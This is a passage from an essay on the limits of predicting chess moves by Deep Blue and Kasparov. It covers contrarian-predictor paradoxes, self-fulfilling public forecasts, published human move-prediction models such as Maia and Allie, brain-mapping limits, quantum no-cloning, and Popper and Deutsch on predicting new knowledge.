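A fast predictor can also get an announced forecast right by announcing it too late for the player to react. If the three-line program needs a tenth of a second to change its move, a forecast that arrives a twentieth of a second before the deadline can be right. A forecast that late would have been of little use to Kasparov, and Rummens and Cuypers say that a predictor that succeeds in this way makes the idea of prediction rather meaningless.

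### Predicting from inside and from outside

Rummens and Cuypers explain the contrarian case with a few equations. Let *P* be the forecast and *A* the move, and write 0 for Qb6 and 1 for axb5. The predictor's task is to make *P* = *A*. The program's rule is *A* = 1 − *P*. Together these give

*P* = 1 − *P*,

and the only solution is one half, which isn't a move.

Suppose the predictor's program prints 0 whenever it can't find a solution. An observer whose forecast never reaches the player can work out that the predictor will announce 0 (Qb6) and the player will respond with 1 (axb5), and so can correctly write down 1 in advance. Determinism guarantees that the predictor will print one particular forecast and that the player will make one particular move, but not that the two will match.

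According to Rummens and Cuypers, Scriven overlooked this distinction. He thought the predictor's information must either be false or imply no choice at all. Complete information does imply the choice, and an outside observer can work it out. But the predictor can't state the answer where the player will learn it, because the statement would then be one of the causes of the choice.

Their ideal observer is outside the universe, but in ordinary life a much smaller separation is enough. An astronomer's calculations exert some gravitational pull on Jupiter, but too little to matter when predicting its orbit. A spectator at the 1997 match had about as little effect on Deep Blue.

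Ismael asks more broadly whether determinism means that something inside the universe could predict everything else in it. She calls such a predictor a natural oracle and argues that determinism doesn't imply that one could exist. To be certain about a future event, an oracle would need to know everything that could affect the event, and know that nothing else could. However much it learned, it could never be sure that it had left nothing out. Relativity makes this worse because no signal travels faster than light. Something happening now half a light-hour away could affect an event here in an hour's time, but nobody here can know about it yet.

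Garrett and Joaquin (2021), in *Ismael on the Paradox of Predictability*, reply that one can resolve the puzzle without denying that natural oracles are possible. Nobody can correctly predict that a friend will have eggs for breakfast if hearing the prediction will make the friend choose something else. The prediction would have to be both true and false, which is impossible whether or not determinism is true or oracles exist. *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability* (2024) also denies that the puzzle implies anything about whether deterministic systems are predictable.

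Dorst, in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, accepts that it is logically impossible to announce a perfect forecast to a working contrarian device, but still asks why. A predictor who will later face such a device can't now know the laws and the state of the world and also work out what follows from them, and it seems mysterious that a future event could prevent this. Dorst prefers Ismael's earlier answer, which relies on the view that laws of nature are only patterns in the whole history of the universe. On this view, the laws depend partly on what the device will do, so nobody inside the universe can already know them.

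For the three-line program, Garrett and Joaquin's answer is enough. The predictor has all the code and knows how the program will react to each forecast, but still can't announce a correct one. Events half a light-hour away make no difference to this result. Ismael's argument about incomplete information is a problem for Laplace's intelligence, but predicting one chess program doesn't require knowledge of the whole universe.

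### When a public forecast can be right

Announcing a forecast doesn't usually make it false, even if the player reacts to it. Rummens and Cuypers write the general case as *P* = *f*(*P*), where *P* is the forecast and *f* is the player's way of reacting, and say that such equations generally have no solution. This seems too pessimistic. A player with two moves can react to the two forecasts in four ways: always play Qb6, always play axb5, play the forecast move, or play the other one. Only the last makes a correct announcement impossible. With 33 legal moves, about 64 per cent of the possible ways of reacting leave at least one forecast that would come true if announced.

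If a player always makes the move it's told has been predicted, the predictor can announce a move without calculating anything and still be correct. Similarly, a bank can fail because everyone believes a forecast that it will fail and withdraws their money, or survive because they believe a forecast that it's safe and leave their money there. Either forecast would be correct if believed, so the forecaster partly decides what happens to the bank.

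Another advantage of forecasts about large groups is that the answer can be a percentage. In 1954, the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately the social scientist Herbert Simon, showed that a public forecast can be exactly right even though people react to it, provided that the reaction is continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast never causes a sudden jump in what people do.

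For example, suppose a secret poll shows that candidate A would get 54 per cent of the vote if nobody published a forecast. Some voters like to support the underdog, so for each percentage point by which the published forecast puts A above 50, A loses a quarter of a point. If the forecast is *x* per cent, A's actual vote is

54 − 0.25 × (*x* − 50).

| Published forecast for A | Actual vote for A |
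|---|---|
| 50% | 54% |
| 53.2% | 53.2% |
| 54% | 53% |
| 60% | 51.5% |

A pollster who publishes the secret figure of 54 per cent will be wrong, because A will then get 53. To find a forecast that will still be right once published, the pollster sets the actual vote equal to the published forecast, *x*, which gives 1.25*x* = 66.5 and *x* = 53.2. Mathematicians call such a value a fixed point. The pollster can also find it by trial and error, using each resulting vote as the next forecast. A forecast of 54 leads to a vote of 53, a forecast of 53 leads to 53.25, and a forecast of 53.25 leads to about 53.19. With the contrarian chess program, the same procedure would alternate between Qb6 and axb5 forever.

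If the actual vote varies continuously with the forecast, there must be a fixed point, meaning a forecast that equals the vote it produces. At a forecast of 0 per cent, the vote can't be lower than the forecast, and at 100 per cent it can't be higher, so the two must be equal at some forecast from 0 to 100 per cent.

Scriven objected that in real elections the vote may jump when the forecast crosses 50 per cent and the predicted winner changes. Suppose A would get 54 per cent of the vote, but 8 per cent of all voters abandon A if the forecast shows A winning. A then gets 46 per cent after any forecast above 50 and 54 per cent after any other, so no forecast is right. If only 3 per cent of voters switched, A would still get 51 per cent, and the pollster could publish that figure and be right.

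He also pointed out that Simon's pollster succeeds by knowing things the voters don't, such as the secret poll's result. One rich contrarian could pay for another poll, work out the correct forecast and vote to make it wrong. But in an election with a million voters, one changed vote moves the result by 0.0001 percentage points, so a forecast rounded to one decimal place would almost always still be correct.

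The same mathematics applies to a single player if the forecast is a probability. Scriven thought that a contrarian who was forecast to do something *r* per cent of the time could defeat the forecast by doing it 100 − *r* per cent of the time. But this rule has a fixed point, since a forecast of 50 per cent comes true. To defeat every forecast, the player needs a rule with a jump, such as always playing axb5 when the forecast probability of that move is 50 per cent or less and never playing it otherwise. A deterministic program can easily follow that rule.

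### People and programs

These arguments apply to programs as well as people. Scriven says that a contrarian motive is simple to program into a computer, though his title is about human behaviour. Nayakar and Srikanth (2012), in *Uncomputability and free will*, use the same kind of proof as Lloyd to show that no program can predict every agent, but they infer that machines can't simulate true free will. The agent that the predictor gets wrong in their proof is itself a program, so the proof can't show that people have an ability that programs lack.

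People also don't always defy forecasts. Rummens and Cuypers suggest that whether someone does depends on what else they learn. A person might reject a forecast after discovering that the forecaster was using it to manipulate them, but otherwise happily do what it said. Someone who plans to help a neighbour mend a shed isn't less free because a friend predicted it. A programmer could give a machine a similar rule, to defy forecasts only under certain conditions.

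Unlike Deep Blue, though, Kasparov in 1997 could overhear a forecast, read one in a newspaper or guess one from how his opponents had prepared. A public forecast might therefore have changed his move, but it couldn't have changed the machine's. A sealed forecast whose contents he couldn't work out would not have had this effect on him. But someone would first have had to forecast his move correctly, without a copy of him to run.

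## How well human moves and choices are predicted in practice

Researchers predict people's moves from records of earlier games, because they have no copy of a human player to run. The best published model predicts the exact move a little over 57 per cent of the time in fast online games. A better model could avoid some of the errors, but any model given only the position and the players' ratings would still make others, because people make different moves in the same position.

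### Predicting people from an engine's scores

*Four Data Science Curveballs* (Regan, 2016) describes a statistical model of human chess moves, which Regan also uses to look for cheating. The model converts a strong engine's scores for all the legal moves into the probability that a player will choose each one. Two numbers describe the player. Sensitivity, *s*, is lower for players who notice smaller differences between moves, and consistency, *c*, is higher for players who make fewer large mistakes.

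His blog post *Stopped Watches and Data Analytics* (2017) gives the formula. Let *x* be how much worse a move is than the engine's first choice, after an adjustment for how lopsided the position is. If the first choice has probability *p*₁, the other move has probability

*p* = *p*₁^*k*, where *k* = e^((*x*/*s*)^*c*).

The model sets *p*₁ so that the probabilities of all legal moves add up to 1. A move as good as the first choice has *x* = 0, so *k* = 1 and the two moves are equally likely. A worse move has a larger *k* and therefore a smaller probability.

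In one of Regan's examples, White can recapture a pawn in three ways. For players rated about 2050, the model gave the engine's first choice a probability of 0.576. The second recapture had a *k* of about 3.56, so its probability was 0.576^3.56, or about 0.14, and the third had a probability of 0.10. In 155 recorded games, 151 players (97%) chose the first, four chose the second and nobody chose the third. The model correctly ranked the first recapture as the most likely but gave it much too low a probability.

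Regan fits *s* and *c* to large collections of moves by players of similar strength. One collection has 26,450 positions from 497 games at normal tournament speeds, all between players rated 2040 to 2060. The players chose the engine's first move 47 per cent of the time, its second 18 per cent and its third 9 per cent. The original model always gives the engine's first move the highest probability, so if it had to name one move, it would match the player's move 47 per cent of the time here.

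Weaker players sometimes prefer a worse move because it looks better at first. To allow for this, Regan added a measure of how each move's score changes as the engine searches deeper. The new version matched the overall statistics five to ten times as closely, but some of its forecasts for single positions were absurd. It gave one rook move the lowest probability it could, one in 100 million, although 94 of the 911 players who reached that position played it.

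Regan compares this to timing runners with a box of stopped watches. If the times on the watches happen to have the same spread as the runners' real times, the overall results look right even though no watch timed anyone. Move-match rates avoid this problem because they compare each forecast with the move played in that position.

### Training a network on human games

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) describes Maia, a set of neural networks trained directly on human games, without the engine's scores. A neural network is a program whose output depends on a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. In training, the network receives a position from a real game and gives every move a probability. The training program then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the move the person actually played more probable, and repeats the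 process with the next position.

The games came from the website Lichess. The researchers trained nine networks, each on 12 million games between players in one 100-point rating range, from the 1100s to the 1900s. They tested the networks on 10,000 other games from each range. They left out each side's first five moves, which many players know by heart, and any move by a player with less than 30 seconds left. This gave about 500,000 positions for each range. The network's most probable move counted as its prediction.

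They gave the same test to two ordinary engines. Stockfish searches much as Deep Blue did, and Leela Chess Zero learned by playing against itself.

| Predictor | Share of human moves matched |
|---|---|
| Stockfish, limited to various search depths | 33–41% |
| Leela, at various stages of its training | up to 46% |
| Maia, nine networks | 46–53% |

Chess websites often limit an engine's search depth to give ordinary players a chance against it, but this doesn't make the engine play like them. Of the Stockfish versions, the strongest was the best at predicting players' moves at almost every level, including those of players it would easily beat. By contrast, each Maia network was most accurate for players close to the level it had been trained on.

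Maia doesn't search. Adding a small search lowered its rate of matching human moves by 5 to 10 percentage points, presumably because the search found good moves that the players had missed. Giving the network the previous 12 plies raised the rate by about 3 points.

### The best results so far

Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, built Allie, which treats a game like a text with moves in place of words. It reads all the moves so far, both players' ratings and the time control. They trained it on 91 million blitz games, in which each player usually has three to five minutes for the whole game. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, then tested their own network, Maia-3, on the 884,049 positions that Zhang and colleagues had used. These results are therefore directly comparable:

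| Model | Sees earlier moves | Move-match rate |
|---|---|---|
| Maia (the network closest to the player's rating) | no | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | no | 52.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | yes | 53.7% |
| Allie without search | yes | 55.7% |
| Allie with search | yes | 55.9% |
| Maia-3 | yes | 57.1% |

GPT-3.5 is a general language model from OpenAI, which nobody designed for chess, though it may have read a great many games during training.

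A newer model, Otter, correctly predicted 55.2 per cent of players' moves in its test (Kumar S, 2026, *Otter*). This rate isn't directly comparable with Maia-3's, because Otter's test used slower games and included the opening moves. The test had 100,000 positions from each of 11 rating ranges, enough to give a good picture of how predictability varies. Otter's rate was 49.5 per cent for players rated below 1100 and rose to 57.4 per cent for those in the 1900s. It was 52.5 per cent in the opening, 55.8 per cent in the middle of the game and 62.5 per cent in the endgame. The move played was among Otter's five most probable 91 per cent of the time, so when its first choice was wrong, the move was usually among its next four.

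Very strong players need a different kind of predictor. Allie's search made almost no difference to its predictions overall but helped with players rated 2300 and above, and Maia-3's largest improvements over earlier models were at the top levels. This fits the earlier argument that a program can't predict a strong player's moves without some of that player's skill.

These results are a poor basis for estimating how predictable Kasparov's moves were, because they come mostly from fast online games and only 205 of the 884,049 positions have ratings above 2850. Maia-3's prediction rate also drops again above 2600, and Monroe and colleagues don't know whether the best players are less predictable or the model isn't good enough yet.

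### Why the rate stops well short of 100 per cent

Players chose different moves in the position with the rook move, which limits how accurate any predictor can be there. Black was about to play move 11, and 911 games in Regan's database had reached the position.

| Black's move | Games | Share |
|---|---|---|
| b6 | 683 | 75.0% |
| Rd8 | 94 | 10.3% |
| a6 | 91 | 10.0% |
| Bd7 | 22 | 2.4% |
| Nd5 | 12 | 1.3% |
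| Others | 9 | 1.0% |

A predictor who knows only the position does best by always answering b6, which is right in 75 per cent of these 911 games. More chess calculation cannot improve on that, because the position is the same in all of them. As with Deep Blue's choice between axb5 and Qb6, varying the answer to match the real frequencies would be less accurate, at about 58 per cent.

The cap can be much lower or higher elsewhere. Lichess' *Entropy in the Opening* applies entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of choices is, to openings in master games. Entropy is the average score that a forecaster who knows the true probabilities would get under log2(1/*p*), the rule used earlier to judge forecasts of Deep Blue's move 36. In a game between Magnus Carlsen and Teimour Radjabov, Black reached a position in which masters had chosen three moves about equally often. If the shares were exactly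 equal, the entropy would be log2(3), about 1.6, and the best predictor would be right a third of the time.

Later in the same game, 430 of 462 earlier players had pushed a pawn to b4, so someone predicting that move could expect to be right 93 per cent of the time. Radjabov moved his bishop to b7 instead. According to the article, the bishop move had recently become more popular than the database suggested. A cap on prediction accuracy calculated from old games can be wrong about new ones because players learn from each other.

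One reason for the spread is that several moves can be about equally good. Regan reports that engines give their top two moves exactly the same score in 8 to 10 per cent of positions. Even then, people tend to favour the move that the engine lists first, and Regan had to adjust his original model for this. His explanation is that the engine usually rated the other move lower earlier in its search, and people may see the move as the engine did at that stage. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that every model predicted moves better as the gap between the best and second-best moves grew, since the only good move is often an obvious one, such as recapturing a piece.

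The spread also mixes differences between players with changes in the same player. The table would be the same whether each of the 911 players had a fixed favourite in this position or each chose b6 with a probability of 75 per cent on any given day. In the first case, a predictor who knew each player's favourite would be right every time, but in the second, knowing who is playing wouldn't help at all.

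There is good evidence that players at the same level choose moves differently. Monroe and colleagues cite work from 2021 in which researchers could reliably identify individual players from just a few of their games. A year later, some of the same researchers got a model to match particular people's moves more often by training it further on those people's games. By 2025, a method called Maia4All could do this with far fewer games by starting from the most similar players already modeled.

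*Maia-2* (2024) also attributes the cap to inconsistency, since even the same player won't always make the same decision in the same position. This is plausible, but it's hard to measure how often it happens. Someone who sees a position twice may remember their first answer, or may have learned since then that it was a mistake. A different answer the second time could therefore come from a change in what the player remembers or knows, so it doesn't show that the first answer was random.

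### Measuring against the best achievable prediction

A match rate of 57 per cent could be excellent or mediocre, depending on the cap. Drew Fudenberg and three co-authors proposed a way to take this into account in *Measuring the Completeness of Economic Models* (2022). They compare a model's improvement over a simple baseline with the largest improvement that anyone could achieve using the same information:

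completeness = (baseline error − model error) / (baseline error − lowest achievable error).

Suppose a simple rule predicts 35 per cent of moves correctly and a model predicts 57 per cent. If the best achievable rate is 60 per cent, the model has made 22 of the possible 25 points of improvement, so its completeness is 88 per cent. If the best achievable rate is 90 per cent, its completeness is only 40 per cent.

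Researchers can estimate the lowest achievable error directly only if many people face exactly the same choice. That is easy to arrange in a laboratory, but most chess positions after the opening occur only once. Regan points out that the positions reached in enough games are the ones players know from books, so the 75 per cent for b6 partly reflects what people have memorised. It is therefore weak evidence of the highest accuracy achievable in a position nobody has seen before.

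Monroe and colleagues suspect that prediction accuracy for weak and average players is capped at around 50 per cent, because larger networks hardly improved predictions at those levels. But any such cap depends on the kind of game and the inputs. Otter matched about 55 per cent of moves by players rated 1300 to 1599 when it was also given how much time they had. This doesn't refute the estimate, because those games were slower and ratings for the two speeds aren't interchangeable, but it is a reason not to treat 50 per cent as a fixed limit on how predictable such players are.

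### The clock

Time affects people's moves, as it did Deep Blue's. Kumar S trained one version of Otter without time information and another with the time control and the time remaining as inputs. The second version's match rate was 2.4 percentage points higher. The gain was similar at every level, from 2.1 points for the weakest players to 2.5 for players rated in the 1600s.

This shows that information about the clock helps a predictor, but not how much harder it is to predict someone who is running out of time. The main test results for Maia, Allie and Maia-3 don't show that either, because they leave out moves by players with under 30 seconds left, which Monroe and colleagues call noisier. The 57.1 per cent therefore applies only to moves made with at least 30 seconds left, and the rate for whole games may well be lower.

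Hurrying adds noise to players' moves, but it also shifts them in predictable ways. Kumar S cites a study in which Johannes Carow and Niklas Witzig found that professionals choose safer moves when they have less time, but take more risks when they are in a worse position. A predictor that takes the clock as an input can learn tendencies like these.

Allie also predicts how long a player will think before moving. The correlation between its predictions and the real times was 0.70, on a scale where 1 is a perfect linear relationship, so the predictions account for about half of the variation in thinking time. It tends to underestimate long thinks. Zhang and colleagues used the predicted times to decide how far Allie should search in each position. This reduced the average gap between its playing strength and its opponents' from 80 rating points to 49, but its match rate was 55.9 per cent with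 or without the adjustment.

### Choices outside chess

Centaur applies a similar method to psychology experiments. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), Marcel Binz and colleagues built it by further training one of Meta's Llama language models on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people. The choices came from 160 experiments, including gambles and memory tests, written out as text. For people whose data wasn't used in training, Centaur predicted choices better than specialised psychological models in nearly every experiment.

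In *Centaur: A model without a theory* (2025), Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues objected that Centaur's good predictions don't show that it works like a human mind. In a memory test, it could repeat 256 digits, while most people manage about seven. This matters even to someone who only wants predictions, because a model can predict people well in familiar experiments and then be wildly wrong when the task changes.

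### More computation or more information?

Monroe and colleagues divide a model's errors into epistemic uncertainty, which a stronger model could remove, and aleatoric uncertainty, which would remain however good the model was. They think errors in predicting weak players' moves are mostly aleatoric, because these players' reasoning is simple but inconsistent. Strong players are more consistent, but it takes a better model to capture their reasoning.

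Their results fit this account. Increasing the network from 5 million parameters to 23 million raised the overall match rate from 55.4 to 56.6 per cent, and increasing it to 79 million raised the rate to 57.1. The benefit was several times larger for strong players than for weak players. Zhang and colleagues also found that doubling Allie's size helped only a little, and concluded that the number of available human games was the main limit. More computation could still help by learning more from those games, or by searching further when predicting experts' moves.

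Adding the seven previous positions raised the small Maia-3 network's rate of correct predictions from 54.0 to 55.4 per cent, mostly because it predicted weaker players better. Going back 31 positions gave no further gain. Kumar S reports that move history improved Otter's accuracy by much more, 5.2 points, but Otter scored only 47.6 per cent without it. Maia-2 reached about 53 per cent on its own test without any history, so some of Otter's gain may come from making up for a weak starting point.

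Earlier moves can help because they reveal something about the person, such as a plan or a weakness. So "aleatoric" errors are unavoidable only for a predictor with a given set of inputs. In the position with 911 games, a predictor that couldn't tell the games apart would be right at most 75 per cent of the time, even with unlimited computation. If it learned which 94 players always moved the rook to d8, it could predict their moves too and be right in 777 of the 911 games, or 85 per cent.

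A match record normally contains the moves, the ratings and perhaps the clock times. It doesn't show whether a player slept badly or studied the exact position the night before. Deep Blue's preparation was in its opening book, which anyone with access to the machine could have copied.

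## Whether unlimited computation would make a person predictable

Running a copy of Deep Blue predicts its move because the copy starts with everything that determines the move. To do the same with Kasparov, a predictor would need a complete description of him at the moment he starts to think. Nobody has such a description, and a faster computer wouldn't produce it.

### Kasparov and Deep Blue side by side

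| What the predictor needs | Deep Blue | Kasparov |
|---|---|---|
| The rules that turn a state into a move | Software and chip designs, which the team wrote and could copy | Nobody has written them down |
| The state when the move begins | Mostly numbers in memory, which engineers can read and save | The wiring, chemistry and activity of his brain, and perhaps of the rest of his body |
| The inputs during the move | The clock, the operators' commands and the timing of messages between processors | Everything he sees, hears and feels |
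| A way to run the move again | Load the saved state and restart | None, because he remembers the first attempt |

The real Deep Blue was harder to inspect than the table suggests, since Hsu said the team couldn't record what all the chess processors were doing. But engineers could have built a slower version that saved everything, while nobody knows how to do that for Kasparov.

The last row matters because restarting lets a predictor learn about a player it doesn't fully understand. It can give a program the same position 1,000 times, changing the clock or a stored result, and see when the move changes. Kasparov would remember the earlier attempts, and that could affect his next move.

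Suppose a predictor has a perfect theory of how Kasparov thinks and knows everything about him except the answers to 20 yes-or-no questions, such as whether he slept well or studied a similar position the night before. The answers could combine in 2^20 ways, so there are about a million possible Kasparovs. With unlimited computation, the predictor could simulate them all. If 70 per cent of them took the rook in game 2, 30 per cent moved the queen, and every version was equally likely, the predictor would forecast a 70 per cent chance of taking the rook. More calculation wouldn't improve that forecast, but learning how he slept might.

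The computer scientist Scott Aaronson also treats information as the main obstacle. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), he argues that to predict Bob, Alice needs only slightly more computing power than Bob has. The harder question is whether she could ever gather the necessary facts about Bob without destroying him.

Even with unlimited computation, a predictor could not learn much about the missing facts from Kasparov's past games. A record of 2,500 games with 40 of his moves in each would contain 100,000 moves. A choice among 33 legal moves conveys at most log2(33), or about 5 bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. The whole record would therefore convey at most about 500,000 bits, or 63 kilobytes. Images of a human brain detailed enough to show its wiring would take up at least 2 zettabytes, or 2 × 10^21 bytes, according to *State of Brain Emulation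 Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025). Most of that data would have nothing to do with chess, but a great many different brains could still have produced the same moves.

Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. It might imitate the writer's style and opinions very well. But if someone asked it about a childhood memory the diary never mentions, it would probably invent one.

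### How much of a brain anyone can record

A predictor could instead try to read Kasparov's state directly. It would need both the wiring of his nerve cells (neurons) and what they were doing when he began to think. Zanichelli and colleagues describe how far researchers had got with five species by 2025:

| Species | Single-neuron activity recorded at once | Wiring mapped |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | about 50% of neurons | complete, in about ten maps |
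| Zebrafish larva | about 80% of the brain | whole brain imaged, tracing unfinished |
| Fruit fly | tens of thousands of neurons | complete for adults of both sexes |
| Mouse | about a million neurons, 1% of the brain | 1 mm³ of the visual cortex |
| Human | very small volumes, in hospital patients | about 1 mm³, or 0.00007% of the brain |

Even these figures overstate how much the recordings capture. The methods that cover the most neurons usually take between one and 30 readings a second, which is too slow to catch every signal, and they run for only minutes or hours. In the cubic millimetre of human brain, researchers had fully checked only 104 of about 16,000 cells.

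Mapping the brain's wiring also kills any subject that is still alive, because researchers preserve the brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph them with an electron microscope. Mapping Kasparov's brain this way would kill him before he could make the move being predicted.

In September 2026, the journal *Cell* published a map of a male fruit fly's whole central nervous system. IlSoftware.it's *La mappa del cervello di una mosca ora fa girare DOOM* reports over 166,000 neurons and about 125 million connections. The New Indian Express' *Scientists map 300 million connections in fruit fly brain* reports about 150,000 neurons and more than 300 million connections, so they may be counting different things. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, according to *O cérebro de uma mosca foi mapeado por completo*, roughly half a million times as many as the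 fly.

Within days, a developer had connected a simulation based on the fly map to the video game *Doom*. But the developer chose which cells would make the player turn or shoot, rather than deriving this from the fly's anatomy. IlSoftware.it points out that the map mainly shows the cells' shapes and connections, and leaves out many of their electrical and chemical properties. Someone who has only the map therefore doesn't know what the fly will do next.

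Computing power is no longer the main obstacle to simulating a person's brain. Researchers have already run simulations with nearly as many neurons as a human brain, though the neurons were highly simplified. Zanichelli and colleagues say that a lack of data limits brain models more fundamentally than hardware does. Nobody yet knows which biological details a faithful copy would need, so even someone who could record any detail wouldn't know when they had recorded enough.

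Partial recordings can still support modest forecasts. Aaronson describes an experiment in which researchers used brain scans to predict, at least four seconds in advance, which of two buttons people would press. They were right about 60 per cent of the time. Years earlier, he had written a simple program that predicted whether people would press G or H next, using patterns in the keys they had already chosen freely. It was regularly right about 70 per cent of the time. A brain scan therefore isn't automatically more informative than a record of what someone has done, though the comparison is loose because the researchers had designed their experiment to prevent earlier presses from giving away later ones.

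All these limits could be temporary. If better instruments removed them, the difference between reading Deep Blue and reading Kasparov would be one of degree, though an enormous one.

### Noise, small disturbances and quantum effects

The difference could be one of kind if physics prevents anyone from reading everything that affects a person's choices.

Neurons are noisy. They fire when channels in their membranes let sodium in, and neuroscientists use probabilities to describe when the channels open and close. Aaronson quotes the neuroscientist Christof Koch as saying that nobody knows how much of this randomness comes from quantum events and how much from the ordinary jostling of molecules. Jostling would affect a forecast much as the timing of Deep Blue's processors would. A predictor who knew where all the molecules were could allow for it, but anyone else would have to give probabilities.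 Noise should matter much less when Kasparov has a queen to recapture than when he is choosing between two moves he likes equally.

Small disturbances may also grow. Suppose, for illustration, that any error in measuring a brain doubles every tenth of a second. Measuring ten times as precisely would keep a forecast accurate for only another third of a second, and measuring a million times as precisely would add two seconds. Over three minutes of thought, an error would double 1,800 times and grow by a factor of about 10^542. Unlimited computation could follow this growth exactly, but only from an exact starting point. Without one, a predictor might still give good probabilities, as weather forecasters do.

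In classical physics, a predictor could in principle measure the starting state to any precision. Quantum physics differs in two ways, and Aaronson thinks people who write about free will usually focus on the wrong one.

They usually pick randomness. Nobody can predict when a radioactive atom will decay, but physicists can calculate the exact probability that it will decay in the next hour. If events like this affected Kasparov's brain, a predictor who knew his quantum state could still give accurate probabilities for his moves. Aaronson doesn't regard this as freedom. He imagines a robot that gets its random numbers from decaying atoms. He argues that if someone replaced the atoms with a program that imitated them, it would be odd to say the robot had lost its free will.

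He is more interested in the fact that nobody can copy an unknown quantum state. Physicists write the state of a qubit, the simplest quantum system, as α|0⟩ + β|1⟩, where α and β determine the chances that a measurement will give 0 or 1. Measuring the qubit gives one of those answers and destroys the remaining information about α and β, so nobody can learn an unknown state this way.

A copying machine can't get round this. Suppose it correctly turns |0⟩ into |00⟩ and |1⟩ into |11⟩. Quantum mechanics is linear, which means that the machine must treat a combination of states as the same combination of the separate results. It therefore produces

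α|00⟩ + β|11⟩.

But two independent copies of the original would be

(α|0⟩ + β|1⟩)(α|0⟩ + β|1⟩) = α²|00⟩ + αβ|01⟩ + αβ|10⟩ + β²|11⟩.

These are the same only if α or β is zero. Physicists call this result the no-cloning theorem. Quantum teleportation can transfer an unknown state to another place, but it destroys the original.

A program's state consists of ordinary 0s and 1s, which anyone with access can read without changing them. Aaronson suggests that a brain might be different, because a single photon could disturb a few molecules near a sodium channel, which could open the channel, make the neuron fire and lead other neurons to fire. If a person's choices depend on details this small, and nobody can measure those details without disturbing them, then nobody can make an exact copy of the person, as they could of a program.

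Aaronson's full proposal is more speculative. He wants the person to be unpredictable even in terms of probabilities, so he needs quantum states that don't come from any process whose statistics an observer could learn. He calls these states freebits and traces them to the beginning of the universe. One possible carrier is the faint radiation left over from soon after the Big Bang, but he points out that someone shielded from it deep in a mine would apparently lose their freedom while there. He says he remains sceptical of the proposal himself.

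The simpler idea, that an exact copy of a brain may be impossible, doesn't require freebits. It depends on facts that Aaronson says nobody knew in 2013, including how long a microscopic disturbance takes to change what a brain does. If it takes days, a predictor who scanned Kasparov in the morning could still forecast his moves that afternoon. The disturbance must also leave no other trace that the predictor could read instead.

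The no-cloning theorem doesn't show that predicting a chess move requires an exact copy of the player. Aaronson himself thinks the brain stores and processes information classically, because delicate quantum states wouldn't last in such a warm, wet environment. A copy of Kasparov without the quantum details might always choose the same move as he did, except when he was almost undecided.

Still, this is the best candidate for a difference of kind, because no amount of computing or engineering would remove it. But it wouldn't separate people from programs as such. An engineer could connect a chess program to a physical device in an unknown quantum state, and then nobody could copy the whole machine exactly either.

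### Whether anyone can predict new knowledge

Some people would expect Kasparov to stay unpredictable even if a predictor could read his brain perfectly, because he can think of things nobody has thought of before. Popper gave the best-known argument of this kind in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). He argued that history depends on what people will discover, and nobody can know today what people will first discover tomorrow, so nobody can predict history scientifically.

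David Deutsch, a physicist who helped found quantum computing, applies the argument to anything that people might affect. In an interview with Walker in *Against Bayesianism*, he imagines someone in 1900 trying to predict the future of energy. Scientists had only just discovered radioactivity, and the forecaster would already have needed the knowledge behind nuclear power to predict it. Even if the forecaster had somehow learned that nuclear power was coming, they might have concluded that people would burn much less fossil fuel and that global warming would not happen. That forecast would have missed the later environmental movement against nuclear power.

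Deutsch thinks that even forecasts of the orbit of Mars depend on what people learn, because they might one day find out how to move the planet and decide to do it. He still accepts predictions that follow from good explanations, and calls the rest prophecy.

In chess, Deutsch's argument would apply when Kasparov finds an entirely new idea. Anyone who predicts the move and knows why it works must already have the idea. But this doesn't rule out someone else having it before Kasparov. A maths teacher can often predict what a class will discover that afternoon, because the discovery is new only to the class. The contradiction Deutsch points to arises when the forecaster is supposed to both have and lack the knowledge, but a predictor with unlimited computation and a full description of Kasparov wouldn't have to lack it.

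Popper's proof was also about a predictor forecasting its own future results, and he applied it to calculating machines as well as scientists. It therefore gives no reason to think that others could predict Deep Blue but not Kasparov.

*David Deutsch on How To Think About The Future*, a post on the forum LessWrong, answers Deutsch's Oxford talk by appealing to Vingean uncertainty. People can know that a good chess program will win without knowing its moves. Similarly, an ordinary player can be confident of losing to Kasparov without knowing how. This shows that new ideas don't make everything about the future unpredictable, although it doesn't help anyone predict Kasparov's exact moves.

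A defender of Deutsch could reply that chess programs are a bad comparison. A program that solved chess would need enormous speed and memory, but it would be doing simple mathematics and creating no knowledge as it played. A weak player could predict its moves with enough computing power, but would need Kasparov's ideas to predict his.

This may well be a real difference between the two players. Kasparov could have explained at length why Deep Blue rejected Qb6, which Deep Blue itself couldn't do. But whether a process counts as mathematics or as creating knowledge doesn't settle whether a predictor can repeat it. The argument also covers only some of Kasparov's moves, because he isn't discovering anything when he plays an opening from memory or recaptures a queen.

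Deutsch's own work in physics makes the argument harder to use against a predictor with unlimited computation. In 1985, he proposed that a universal computer could perfectly simulate any finite physical system. According to Aaronson, as far as anyone knows, a quantum computer of the kind Deutsch defined could simulate the whole universe by taking its initial state as input and running the laws of physics forward.

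If that is right, a computer given Kasparov's complete state and all his future sensory input could simulate him at the board. The simulated Kasparov would consider the same lines, feel the same suspicion of the machine and come up with any new idea the real Kasparov would have had. Deutsch thinks that a suitable program could create knowledge just as people do, so he should accept that the simulation creates it too.

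The computer would then get the answer by thinking, but the answer would still be a prediction because it would be recorded before the real Kasparov moves. Deutsch can still say that nobody predicted the idea before it existed, since the simulation had to create it first. But he can't say that Kasparov's move must stay unpredictable no matter how much computation the predictor uses.

Aaronson goes further, arguing that no test could distinguish a perfect predictor of someone from a second copy of that person, so it is unclear why one should count as the real person and the other only as a model. If he is right, the envelope contains the decision of a second Kasparov. Predicting Deep Blue's move by running a second Deep Blue works the same way. If their thinking is computationally irreducible, running a copy may be the only way to predict either of them.

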